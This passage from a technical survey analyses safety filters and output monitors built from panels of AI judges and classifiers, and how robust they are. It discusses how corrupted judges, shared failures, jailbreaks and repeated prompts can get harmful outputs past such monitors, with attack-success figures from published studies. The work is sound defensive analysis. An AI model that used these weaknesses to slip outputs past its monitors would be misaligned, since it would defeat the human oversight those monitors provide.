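In an example where a response's true score is 3, sound judges give it exactly 3 on every attribute and corrupted judges give it 0. The mean falls by one point for each corrupted judge. Both kinds of median stay at 3 with one corrupted judge and drop to 0 with two.

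| Corruption rate r | Two or three judges corrupted | RMSE of the mean | RMSE of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 21.6% | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.73 | 2.12 |

The median has the smaller error only when r is below one sixth. Above that rate, the error it adds on items where it fails completely is larger than the error it avoids on items where it ignores a single corrupted judge.

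This probably explains the near-tie when corrupted scores are zero better than the paper does. Acharya and colleagues say the mean copes because corrupted values at the midpoint of the scale leave it unchanged. But zero is at the end of the scale, and replacing scores with zero at a 30 percent rate lowers the expected mean from 3 to 2.1.

They also tested a harmless replacement, swapping judges' scores for the reference ratings plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. All three rules became more accurate as they replaced more scores, which implies that the judges' errors were larger than this noise. The mean was slightly more accurate than the other two, as expected when errors are small and unbiased.

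### Using such a panel as a safety filter

The benchmarks measure the quality of responses, and none of them tests whether a response is safe to show. RMSE doesn't count misses or false alarms, which also depend on each item's margin.

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) is closer to a safety filter. It scores medical answers from AI systems on several kinds of harm, taking the median of five judges' scores for each kind. With at most two unreliable judges, this median is only guaranteed to lie between the lowest and highest scores of the three reliable ones. The paper states that it equals the median of those three, which is not always true. If the reliable judges return 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and the other two return 0, the median of all five is 0.1, while the reliable judges' median is 0.2.

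Taking the median separately for each kind of harm can also hide agreement that a response is dangerous. Suppose three judges score a response on three kinds of harm and return (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4). Every judge has found a severe problem, but the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). The geometric median equals the mean, which is 1.33 for each kind of harm. If each judge first reduces its scores to one verdict, all three vote to flag the response.

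Parser failures matter more in a filter than on a quality benchmark, because a failure recorded as zeros for harm means "harmless". In *No-Harm-Jury*'s evaluation code, a judge whose output stayed unreadable after several retries would have counted as a vote that the answer was safe, although this never happened in the reported runs. A filter can instead leave out judges whose output is unreadable, but if this reduces the panel from three judges to two, the median becomes the average of the two scores and the panel can no longer tolerate a corrupted judge.

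Acharya and colleagues report average failure rates of 0.59 percent on HelpSteer 2 and 3.38 percent on HelpSteer 3, with a maximum of 33 percent. They attribute the maximum to Gemma 4B, the smallest judge, but the chart in their workshop version shows no open-weight judge failing on more than 16 percent of the HelpSteer 3 items. The open-weight judges' rates in that chart do average 3.38 percent, so the 33 percent apparently belongs to one of three Claude models that the researchers ran only for reference.

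If three judges each failed independently on 16 percent of items, at least two would fail on 6.9 percent of them. If each failed on 33 percent, at least two would fail on 25 percent. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since a long or unusual text may confuse several judges at once.

### Effective panel size

Judges who make the same mistakes add less information than their number suggests. Suppose every judge's error has variance σ² and every pair of judges has an error correlation of γ. The variance of the mean is then

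σ² · (1 + (n − 1)γ)/n.

Independent judges would reach the same variance with a panel of only

n/(1 + (n − 1)γ)

members, which is the effective panel size. It can never exceed 1/γ. With γ = 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones, and even an infinite panel is worth only two.

Acharya and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.49 on both HelpSteer benchmarks and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. By the formula, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent judges on HelpSteer and 1.2 on UltraFeedback. Acharya and colleagues use this to explain why three judges are enough, and the error rates they measured did level off at about three.

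However, these are correlations between the judges' scores, while the formula uses correlations between their errors, as defined in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). Accurate judges give similar scores because they are rating the same responses. If true quality varies as much as the judges' errors do, the judges' scores have a correlation of 0.5 even when their errors are independent.

The RoPoLL paper also records whether each judge came within a set distance of the reference rating, which is closer to the quantity the formula uses. On this measure, the average correlations between judges were 0.45 to 0.53, which again gives three judges an effective size of about 1.5.

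Other studies that measure errors directly also find that a panel is equivalent to only a few independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Together they were right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent.

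*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same kind of measure on similar tasks and found that 32 judges had an effective size of 1.97 to 2.23. By a different measure, which compares the whole spread of the judges' answers with the spread of human answers, the 32 judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8 human annotators.

### Why effective size is not a breakdown point

To control the median of nine judges, an adversary must corrupt five, however correlated the judges are. An effective size of two doesn't lower that number, because the formula describes how much noise averaging removes and assumes that no judge is corrupted. Choosing three judges because the effective size levels off therefore ignores a benefit of larger panels. Moving from three judges to five hardly reduces the noise, but it raises the number of corrupted judges that the median tolerates from one to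 two.

A panel with a high effective size can also have a serious weakness. Suppose nine judges normally err independently on 30 percent of items, but one shared failure makes all of them wrong on another 1 percent. Their error correlation is only about 0.02, and their effective size is 7.6. An attacker who can find items in that 1 percent still defeats the panel every time. In Kohli's tests, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

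Correlation between judges' errors does affect how often a majority of them are wrong on the same item. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates this with a beta-binomial model, in which each item has its own failure probability. For juries made of repeated calls to one language model, the predicted accuracy was within two percentage points of the actual accuracy. The error correlations in those juries were 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax.

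The same model gives the chance that a majority of judges is corrupted at once, for a correlation of 0.5 between corruption events:

| Corruption rate per judge | Correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 8.8% | 8.4% | 8.1% |
| 30% | 0 | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 28.6% | 28.1% | 27.8% |

If each judge independently has a 10 percent chance of being corrupted, going from three judges to nine makes a corrupted majority about 30 times less likely. The larger panel barely helps when corruption has a correlation of 0.5 between judges. An adversary who takes over judges one by one still has to corrupt more of them in a larger panel, but adding judges offers little protection against causes that affect many of them together.

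Replacing judges may help more than adding them. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with models ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy. This raised one measure of the panel's diversity by 25 to 56 percent and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The strong models they removed had mostly made the same mistakes as one another. One of the four data sets contained comments labelled for toxicity, so the result extends to at least one task that resembles safety filtering. But these were ordinary comments, not ones written to mislead the whole panel.

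## Trimmed means and medians of classifier probabilities

Many classifiers return a probability for each possible label instead of a single score. A system that uses several of them has to combine their lists of probabilities and then choose a label. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies how well such a system works when some of the lists are corrupted.

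In this setting, n organisations each hold a classifier that they don't want to share. A central server sends every query to all n classifiers, and each returns a list of probabilities that add up to 1. For any query, up to m of the classifiers, where m is less than n/2, may be corrupted and return any valid list. The server has no information about which ones are corrupted, and they may change from one query to the next.

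The paper is about classification in general, and its tests use photographs and news articles. It is relevant to safety filters because these filters also turn pooled probabilities into a label, such as "harmful" or "benign".

### Combining probabilities class by class

Suppose five classifiers sort a prompt into three classes, and classifier E is corrupted.

| | Benign | Violence | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
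| Classifier A | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Classifier B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Classifier C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Classifier D | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Classifier E (corrupted) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean | **0.47** | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean, t = 1 | 0.38 | **0.50** | 0.10 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.40 | **0.50** | 0.10 |

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean trims each class's probabilities separately, so it can drop different classifiers for different classes. Here it drops A and E for "benign", but D and E for "fraud". The results may not add up to 1, which doesn't matter because the server only picks the largest. The mean labels the prompt benign, while the trimmed mean and the median label it violent.

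With only two classes, the probabilities of "harmful" and "benign" add up to 1, so picking the class with the larger trimmed mean is the same as comparing the trimmed mean for "harmful" with τ = 0.5. The counts from the seven-judge example then apply directly.

With three or more classes, a filter that picks the most probable class can pass a prompt that is probably harmful. If the combined probabilities are 0.4 for "benign", 0.3 for "violence" and 0.3 for "fraud", the filter picks "benign", although the total probability of harm is 0.6. A filter that only has to decide whether to block should therefore add up each classifier's probabilities for the harmful classes before combining the classifiers.

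### Close to the average, but the wrong label

Guarantees for trimmed means usually limit how far the result can be from the average of the uncorrupted members, but even a small distance can change the label. Dhasade and colleagues give an example with three classifiers. With one choice of numbers, the classifiers return (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.50, 0.47, 0.03), so their average is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01). A rule that returned (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) would be only 0.014 away from the average, but it would pick the second class instead of the first.

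A guarantee for the label therefore has to take into account the margin, which is the gap between the two most probable classes in the average. Dhasade and colleagues use the average that all n classifiers would have produced without corruption. They also measure how much the uncorrupted classifiers disagree, by taking the standard deviation of their probabilities for each class. Call the largest of these σ. If the server drops m values from each end, the trimmed mean gives the same label as the uncorrupted average whenever

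margin > 2σ · (√(κn/(n − m)) + √(m/(n − m))),

where κ = 6m/(n − 2m) · (1 + m/(n − 2m)).

The label can't change if every class's probability moves by less than half the margin, so the proof bounds two sources of movement. The first square root bounds the distance between the trimmed mean and the average of the sound classifiers, and the second bounds the distance between that average and the average of all n. The second error would remain even if the server could identify the corrupted classifiers, because it would still lack their true answers.

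With 17 classifiers, the guarantee requires a margin above 1.8σ for one corrupted classifier, 5.6σ for four and 59σ for eight. These requirements are much stricter than necessary. If 16 of the classifiers are certain of the right class and one is certain of another, the margin is 0.88 and σ is 0.24. The guarantee then covers only two corrupted classifiers, but the trimmed mean keeps the right label until the eighth is corrupted.

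The quantities in the condition do matter. When Dhasade and colleagues trained the classifiers on more similar data, the margin grew relative to σ and the trimmed mean made fewer errors. However, the guarantee covers only agreement with the uncorrupted average, which can itself give the wrong label.

### A learned aggregator

Dhasade and colleagues also propose replacing the fixed rule with a small neural network of a type called DeepSet. It works in three steps:

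1. One network converts each classifier's probabilities into a list of features.
2. The server averages these lists.
3. A second network turns the average into a final probability for each class.

The order of the classifiers does not affect the result, which makes it easier to train the network against corruption because there are only 3,213 ways to choose between one and four corrupted classifiers out of 17, compared with 61,489 if order mattered. The training program samples 300 of these choices, searches for corrupted outputs that cause large errors in each, and adjusts the network to give the right label anyway. This requires labelled examples on the server, so the researchers set aside 10 percent of the training data.

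When the system is in use, the server replaces the average in step 2 with a coordinate-wise trimmed mean. Dhasade and colleagues leave trimming out of the training because it would make training even slower. Training against corruption already took about an hour and a half, compared with one to three minutes for ordinary training.

### Accuracy under six attacks

The tests used two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and a set of news articles, AG-News. In the main tests, four of 17 classifiers were corrupted. The researchers divided the training data unevenly, so each classifier was trained on many examples of some classes and few of others.

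The experiments used six attacks. The attacker knew how the server combined the probabilities in four of them but not in the other two. The table gives the percentage of correct labels. In the "mild attack", the corrupted classifiers return distorted versions of their own answers. The "worst attack" is whichever of the six lowered each combining rule's accuracy the most.

| Rule | CIFAR-100, no corruption | CIFAR-100, mild attack | CIFAR-100, worst attack | CIFAR-10, worst attack | AG-News, worst attack |
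|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80.0 | 78.8 | 39.3 | 24.6 | 54.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 73.6 | 65.8 | 41.7 | 27.8 | 53.2 |
| Geometric median | 77.0 | 75.4 | 39.0 | 25.4 | 52.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 77.8 | 74.8 | 44.9 | 27.2 | 55.3 |
| Learned aggregator with trimming | 79.6 | 78.0 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 77.5 |

Under the worst attack, the trimmed mean is at most 5.6 points more accurate than the plain mean. The gain is probably small because each probability lies between 0 and 1, so four corrupted classifiers can shift the mean for any class by at most 4/17, or about 0.24. The trimmed mean stays within the range of the uncorrupted classifiers' probabilities, but that range is wide when those classifiers were trained on different data.

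Trimming helps more against some of the other attacks. Under an attack that tries to maximise the error, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 74.9 percent with the trimmed mean and 66.6 percent with the mean. But when each corrupted classifier used a different attack, the mean was slightly better, at 73.1 percent compared with 72.3 percent for the trimmed mean.

The number of corrupted classifiers mattered more than the choice of fixed rule. The trimmed mean's worst result on CIFAR-100 was 56.2 percent with three corrupted classifiers and 44.9 percent with four.

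The learned aggregator beat the best fixed rule by 4.7 to 22.2 points under the worst attack. Most of this advantage comes from one attack that works the same way as the search used in training. Dhasade and colleagues exclude that attack when they compare versions of their own aggregator, because it would favor the versions trained against it. Without it, the advantage in the main comparison shrinks to between 1.4 and 3.4 points, and the median is the best fixed rule on all three data sets.

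Trimming the learned features also helped about as much as the computationally demanding training. In a test on CIFAR-100 with more unevenly divided data, the learned aggregator's worst accuracy over the remaining five attacks was 30.8 percent with neither protection, 55.0 with trimming alone, 54.1 with training alone and 56.7 with both. On CIFAR-10, using both raised accuracy from 32.1 to 43.0 percent, while either one alone raised it only to about 35.6.

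### How much to trim

The researchers set the trimming amount t to the true number of corrupted classifiers, which an operator wouldn't normally know. If t is too low, some corrupted values can remain after trimming. For example, with 17 classifiers, four of them corrupted, and t = 3, one corrupted value can be among the 11 that the server averages and shift the result by up to 1/11.

If t is too high, the server discards sound answers, including those of a minority that may be right. Suppose 13 of 17 classifiers assign a prompt a harm probability of 0, and the other four, which were trained on more examples of this kind of harm, assign it 1. With t = 4, the trimmed mean is 0. The plain mean is 0.24, high enough to flag the prompt at τ = 0.2.

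The guarantee that Dhasade and colleagues start from requires zero error when all the sound members agree exactly. Any rule with this guarantee for four corrupted members, whether or not it trims, must return 0 here, because the four dissenters could be the corrupted ones.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, work out the general cost. Take any rule with this guarantee for t corrupted members, when m are actually corrupted and m is at most t. In the worst case, the squared error is at least

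t/(n − m − t)

times the variance among the sound members. With 17 members and no corruption, this factor is 0.31 for t = 4 and 0.89 for t = 8.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect in federated learning, where participants train a shared model by sending updates to a server. They used CIFAR-10 with 16 participants, and the corrupted ones sent random numbers. The table gives the final model's accuracy in percent, where random guessing would score 10.

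| Dropped from each end | Similar data, none corrupted | Similar data, 4 corrupted | Very uneven data, none corrupted | Very uneven data, 4 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 65.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 25.7 | 51.9 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 75.8 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 43.4 | 43.7 |

When the participants had similar data, trimming too much reduced performance by about two points, while trimming one too few reduced it by about 50. With very uneven data, unnecessary trimming reduced performance by up to 22 points.

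Chen and colleagues advise never underestimating the number of corrupted participants, and overestimating it as little as possible. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) suggests assuming the largest number that the rule can tolerate. Under that assumption, the trimmed mean of an odd number of scores is their median.

This advice suits training better than filtering. Training updates have no fixed scale and their errors build up over hundreds of rounds, whereas probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and an error on one query doesn't carry over to the next. This probably explains the results of Dhasade and colleagues' tests. Under the worst attack in each test, taking the plain mean of the probabilities was at most 6.7 points less accurate than taking the trimmed mean, but taking the plain mean of the updates reduced the shared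 model to guessing.

Trimming too much also reduces accuracy when a server combines probabilities. With no corruption and fairly evenly divided data, the median was 3.8 points less accurate than the mean on CIFAR-100. With very uneven data, the gap was 12.9 points. When only a few classifiers are accurate on a class, the median usually discards their probabilities.

If faults are random, t should be higher than the expected number of corrupted members. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) includes such a margin when trimming corrupted data in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). If each member of a panel of 17 independently has a 20 percent chance of being corrupted, the expected number is 3.4. There is a 45 percent chance that more than three are corrupted, and t must be at least six to keep the chance of more than t corrupted members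 below 5 percent.

Formulas from statistical theory don't help much with small panels. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) splits the data into two halves of N values each, and uses one half to decide where to cut off the other. The share to cut at each end is

8η + 12 · ln(4/δ)/N,

where η is the share of corrupted values and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Even with no corruption and δ = 0.05, N must be at least 106 before this share falls below one half.

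*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a general method for turning an estimator that needs to be given a tight upper bound on the corrupted share into one that doesn't, with almost no loss of accuracy. But no method can determine from the 17 probabilities alone whether the four dissenting classifiers are corrupted or right.

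A more practical option is to try several values of t. *Robust variable selection for model-based learning in presence of adulteration* (2020) describes a procedure for choosing which variables to use in a statistical model. It starts with heavy trimming and tracks how the selection changes as the trimming is reduced. A filter could do the same with its labels using almost no extra computation, because it doesn't have to run the classifiers again. In the five-classifier example, the label is "benign" for t = 0 and "violence" for t = 1 and t = 2. An operator could send prompts whose label changes with t to a human reviewer and let the filter handle the rest.

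### Trimming scores from language models

Little work from 2025 and 2026 trims the scores of language-model judges or reward models (models that score responses so developers can train another model on the scores). Acharya and colleagues included the trimmed mean only to compare it with the geometric median. Work on reward models mostly uses other rules. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists the mean, the lowest score and a mean adjusted for uncertainty as the standard ways to combine scores from several reward models, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) discusses the same three.

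The median is more common, but it is often used to reduce noise. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI tools that advise patients on how urgently they need care, a language model scored each case seven times with the same instructions, and the researchers kept the median. This reduces random variation between runs, but all seven scores share the biases of the model that produced them.

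Trimming can strengthen a bias that most judges share. If five of seven judges give long answers too high a score, the two that don't will often have the lowest scores, and a trimmed mean with t = 2 drops both. *VoirDire* (2026) addresses this by testing the judges instead of looking for outliers. It changes features such as an answer's length or formatting while trying to keep its quality the same, and measures how much each judge's score changes. It then weights the judges to make the combined score less sensitive to these features. Compared with existing ways of combining judges, this reduced the average error by up to 26.8 percent on numerical scores and raised accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points on yes-or-no and preference tasks.

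## Output monitors that require several approvals: HeteroGuard and repeated checking

A panel of judges can also check a model's response before the user sees it. Each judge votes on whether the response is harmful, and the monitor releases it only if enough judges approve. Unlike a prompt filter, the monitor doesn't have to block anything when the model has already refused a harmful request.

### Three weak judges from a pool of six

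*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds an output monitor from small, inexpensive judge models. Three judges read each prompt and response and answer 1 for harmful or 0 for safe. If at least two answer 1, the response falls outside what the paper calls the safety boundary. The judges come from a pool of six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different model family because dissimilar models should make different mistakes.

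Five target models answered the same 5,000 prompts, of which 30 percent were benign, 30 percent malicious and the rest complex or borderline. For each target, the researchers tested all 20 possible three-judge panels from the pool. They compared these mixed panels with three copies of Llama 3.1, whose votes differ only through random sampling, and with Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, supplied the reference labels. Another large model agreed with it on 99 of 100 responses, but at most nine of those were harmful, so the agreement is weak evidence that Qwen3-235B labels harmful responses accurately.

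The paper's best-known result is that responses outside the boundary were up to 16 times as likely to be harmful as responses overall. The median ratio across panels was between 4.1 and 8.4, depending on the target. The paper attributes the 16-fold figure to GLM-4-9B, which can't be right. About 8 percent of that model's responses were harmful, so even a panel that flagged only harmful responses would reach a ratio of about 12.5. The figure probably belongs to a target with a smaller share of harmful responses.

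A monitor can have a high ratio and still miss most harmful responses. On GLM-4-9B, the median panel flagged 44 percent of the harmful responses. About 5 percent of the responses it let through were harmful, compared with 8 percent without a monitor. Chen, Cai and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a way to decide which responses need closer review, not as a complete safeguard.

### Votes as a risk grade

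The number of votes can also show how risky a response is. The paper suggests treating responses with no votes as low risk, logging those with one, sending those with two to a stronger reviewer and reserving the strictest measures for those with three.

Suppose that 8 percent of responses are harmful and that each judge independently flags half of the harmful ones and 5 percent of the benign ones. Each vote to flag multiplies the odds of harm by 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each vote to pass multiplies them by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The probability of harm is 1 percent with no votes to flag, 19 percent with one, 82 percent with two and 99 percent with three. In the experiments, the harmful share also rose with each vote to flag, most steeply between one and two. But only about half of the responses that the median panel flagged on GLM-4-9B were harmful, because real judges share some of their false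 alarms.

Each grade requires its own number of votes, so the grades differ in how many corrupted judges they tolerate. One corrupted judge can keep any response out of the top grade or raise any harmless response out of the bottom grade. The software counts an unreadable answer as a vote for "safe", so even a judge that only malfunctions can keep a response out of the top grade.

### Where mixed panels did not help

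The table gives the percentage of harmful responses each monitor caught and the percentage of benign ones it flagged. The figures for mixed panels are medians over the 20 combinations.

| Target model | Mixed panel: caught | Mixed panel: false alarms | Three Llamas: caught | Three Llamas: false alarms | Llama Guard: caught | Llama Guard: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6 | 3.5 | 49.6 | 5.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
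| GLM-4-32B | 41.4 | 4.7 | 51.4 | 6.4 | 26.7 | 6.4 |
| Phi-4 | 21.6 | 2.9 | 30.6 | 3.2 | 23.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5 | 10.8 | 37.9 | 4.8 | 36.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2 | 12.9 | 36.6 | 4.8 | 13.2 | 0.6 |

The mixed panels didn't beat the three Llamas on both measures for any target. On the GLM models and Phi-4, they raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer harmful responses. On the Qwen models, they caught more but raised over twice as many false alarms. Chen, Cai and colleagues argue that the gain on GLM-4-9B, where the harmful share of flagged responses rose from 43.6 to 52.5 percent, did not come just from flagging more cautiously. But the panel also caught fewer harmful responses there, which suggests that caution explains at least part of the gain.

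The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of diversity from the quality of the judges. Some models in the pool flag far more readily than others, and the single-family baseline used only Llama. Testing a separate panel of three copies of each of the six models would show whether mixing helps or whether Llama just flags more or less readily than the others. Mixed panels give an operator more combinations of detection and false-alarm rates to choose from, but choosing well requires labelled examples from the target model.

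### Repeated checking with regeneration

HeteroGuard grades a response and leaves the next step to the operator. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, have the model try again. Their method, Repeated Checking with Regeneration, works as follows:

1. A generator proposes a response.
2. n checkers vote on it. They are copies of one model with the same instructions, and differ only because the model samples its answers at random.
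3. If at least k checkers approve, the system delivers the response. Otherwise it discards the response and returns to step 1.

With six checkers and k = 4, three votes against a response are enough to reject it. The vote tolerates three corrupted checkers before a miss and two before a wrongful rejection. A wrongful rejection usually leads only to another attempt, so an operator can set a stricter quorum than in an ordinary filter.

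The drawback is that a harmful request also gets more attempts. Suppose that a share g of the proposals for some prompt is harmful, and that the checkers pass a harmful proposal with probability a and a benign one with probability b. Each attempt delivers a harmful response with probability ga and a benign one with probability (1 − g)b. If neither happens, the system starts afresh with the same probabilities. The harmful share of delivered responses is therefore

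ga / (ga + (1 − g)b).

Checking multiplies the odds of harm, g/(1 − g), by a/b. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.9, it divides the odds by 18. For an ordinary prompt with g = 1 percent, 0.06 percent of delivered responses are harmful. If an attack makes 90 percent of proposals harmful, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:2, so one third of delivered responses are harmful.

On the same attack, a single attempt delivers a harmful response for 4.5 percent of requests and no response for 86.5 percent, so one third of the responses it delivers are harmful. With unlimited retries, every request eventually gets a response, and one third of those responses are harmful.

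### Why retries need a limit

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for the chance of delivering a correct answer from a fixed number of attempts. The same reasoning applies to harmful ones. If s = ga + (1 − g)b is the chance that an attempt delivers anything, the chance of a harmful delivery within N attempts is

(ga/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

With the probabilities above, this gives:

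| Attempts allowed | Ordinary prompt gets a response | Attack gets a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 11.8% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 25.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 33.3% |

Almost all the benefit to ordinary users comes from the second and third attempts, while the risk from attacks keeps growing after that.

Each rejection also makes it more likely that the prompt is an attack. Suppose 1 percent of prompts are attacks of this kind and the rest are ordinary. The checkers reject 86.5 percent of proposals for an attack but 10.9 percent for an ordinary prompt. After three rejections in a row, the probability that the prompt is an attack rises from 1 percent to 84 percent, so most fourth attempts would be for attacks.

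The best limit on attempts depends on how bad a harmful delivery is. In this example, the system should make at most three attempts if one harmful delivery outweighs ten benign ones, and at most two if it outweighs a hundred. If it outweighs a thousand, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average, so the system needs better checkers.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in programming. They had models write programs until one passed a set of tests, then used stricter tests to find which accepted programs were wrong. Problems that took more attempts were usually harder, and more of the accepted programs for them were wrong. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero.

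An attacker can get around a limit on attempts per request by sending the same prompt again. With one attempt per request, ten requests yield at least one harmful response 37 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent when attempts are unlimited. The limit therefore has to count rejections across a user's requests.

### Two experiments with six checkers

Watts and Sokol tested their method, without a retry limit, on two tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model's final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. In the second, a customer service bot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret, and one attack prompt got it to reveal something about the password in 11 of 50 trials.

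They first had 50 checkers assess each of these responses. In the maths task, the checkers approved right answers 72.9 percent of the time and wrong answers 20.6 percent of the time. In the password task, they approved safe responses 95.3 percent of the time and leaks 18.4 percent of the time. The researchers then ran the full system with six checkers until it had delivered 1,000 responses for each task. The failure rate was 15.6 percent in the maths task and 3.2 percent in the password task. Each delivered maths answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

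The paper says these runs required k = 4 approvals, but its own formula suggests that k was 3. With the measured approval rates, the formula predicts failure rates of 3.7 and 0.4 percent for four approvals, and 15.5 and 2.2 percent for three. The paper prints the second pair as its predictions. The checkers also accepted 42 percent of the maths proposals, close to the 43 percent predicted for three approvals and well above the 31 percent predicted for four. Requiring four approvals might therefore have given better results than the paper reports.

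The fall from 22 to 3.2 percent in the password result overstates how well the vote worked. The checkers rejected 136 leaks in that run and let 32 through, so only about 15 percent of the proposals were leaks to begin with. The vote passed 19 percent of the leaks, no better than the 18 percent that a single checker had approved earlier. If the checkers had judged each leak independently with the same approval rate, a vote with k = 3 would have passed only 8 percent. Most of the checkers evidently approved some of the same leaks, as expected from six copies of the same model.

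Watts and Sokol allow for this in a second estimate, which gives each sampled response its own approval rate and predicts failure rates of 17.2 and 4.2 percent. They extrapolate from it that a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked response in the maths task and 160 times as much in the password task. A sample of 50 or 100 responses is too small to support that extrapolation. If one proposal in a thousand is harmful and always fools the checkers, a sample of 50 will miss it 95 percent of the time, but the failure rate can't fall below about one in a thousand however many approvals are required.

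Their theorem explicitly requires that, of all the responses the generator could produce, the one with the highest approval rate is safe. The system can then set the required share of approvals between that rate and the highest approval rate of any harmful response. As the number of checkers grows, each response's share of approvals settles near its own approval rate. The chance that a harmful response passes then falls exponentially, while the computation needed rises only in proportion to the number of checkers. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can verify the assumption for every possible response. An attacker would try to violate it by getting the generator to produce a harmful response that the checkers tend to approve.

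A majority vote can do worse than a single checker if some harmful responses fool most checkers. Suppose one in ten harmful proposals passes each checker with probability 0.6, the other nine never pass, and benign proposals pass with probability 0.9. One checker passes 6 percent of harmful proposals, and a majority of nine passes 7.3 percent. For the attack with g = 90 percent, using the majority instead of one checker raises the harmful share of deliveries from 37.5 to 39.8 percent. Iyengar proves that, in general, extra votes increase the harmful share in the long run when they multiply wrong approvals by a larger factor than right ones. Real language-model judges met this condition on a set of maths problems but not on a set of science questions.

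### Letting any filter block

The strictest approval rule releases a text only if every filter approves. The main evidence for it comes from *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* by Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), who ran ten jailbreak attacks on seven models and checked the prompts and responses with six filters. They found that nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter.

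They also measured false alarms on 417 benign prompts about the same sensitive topics as the harmful ones, such as the history of bomb technology:

| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged, no jailbreak | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3, a reasoning model | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

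PromptGuard flagged every prompt, so a system in which any of the six filters can block would answer none of them. Its detections also don't show that it can recognize attacks. A system using only the other five would have a false alarm rate of 36 percent if the filters' mistakes were independent, and between 14 and 43 percent however those mistakes overlapped. Rates on everyday prompts would be lower.

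The main finding doesn't depend on PromptGuard, because o3 alone let through less than 10 percent of the prompts in nearly every test. But that left little for the other filters to add. The attacks were also mostly designed to beat the model rather than the filters, so they don't show what an attacker who knows about the filters could do.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna and tested them against attacks designed to get past them. The best safeguard, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, reduced the attack success rate from 74 to 3.0 percent on its own. All seven together reduced it to 2.3 percent, which is too close to 3.0 percent to distinguish from chance. The guard model alone refused 26 percent of the harmless prompts, while all seven together refused 83 percent. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, all seven together refused 398.

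An operator can limit false alarms by raising each filter's threshold for flagging a text. To keep k filters from together flagging more than 1 percent of benign texts, it is enough that each flags at most 1/k percent, however their mistakes overlap. But each filter then also catches fewer harmful texts. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) shows how soon adding detectors can stop helping. In a test of alarms for changes in a classifier's inputs, the best single detector caught 46 of 49 changes, the best pair caught 48, and adding a third brought no improvement. The test kept each detector's threshold unchanged, so the comparison favors larger groups, which can raise more false alarms.

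### Combinations in deployed systems

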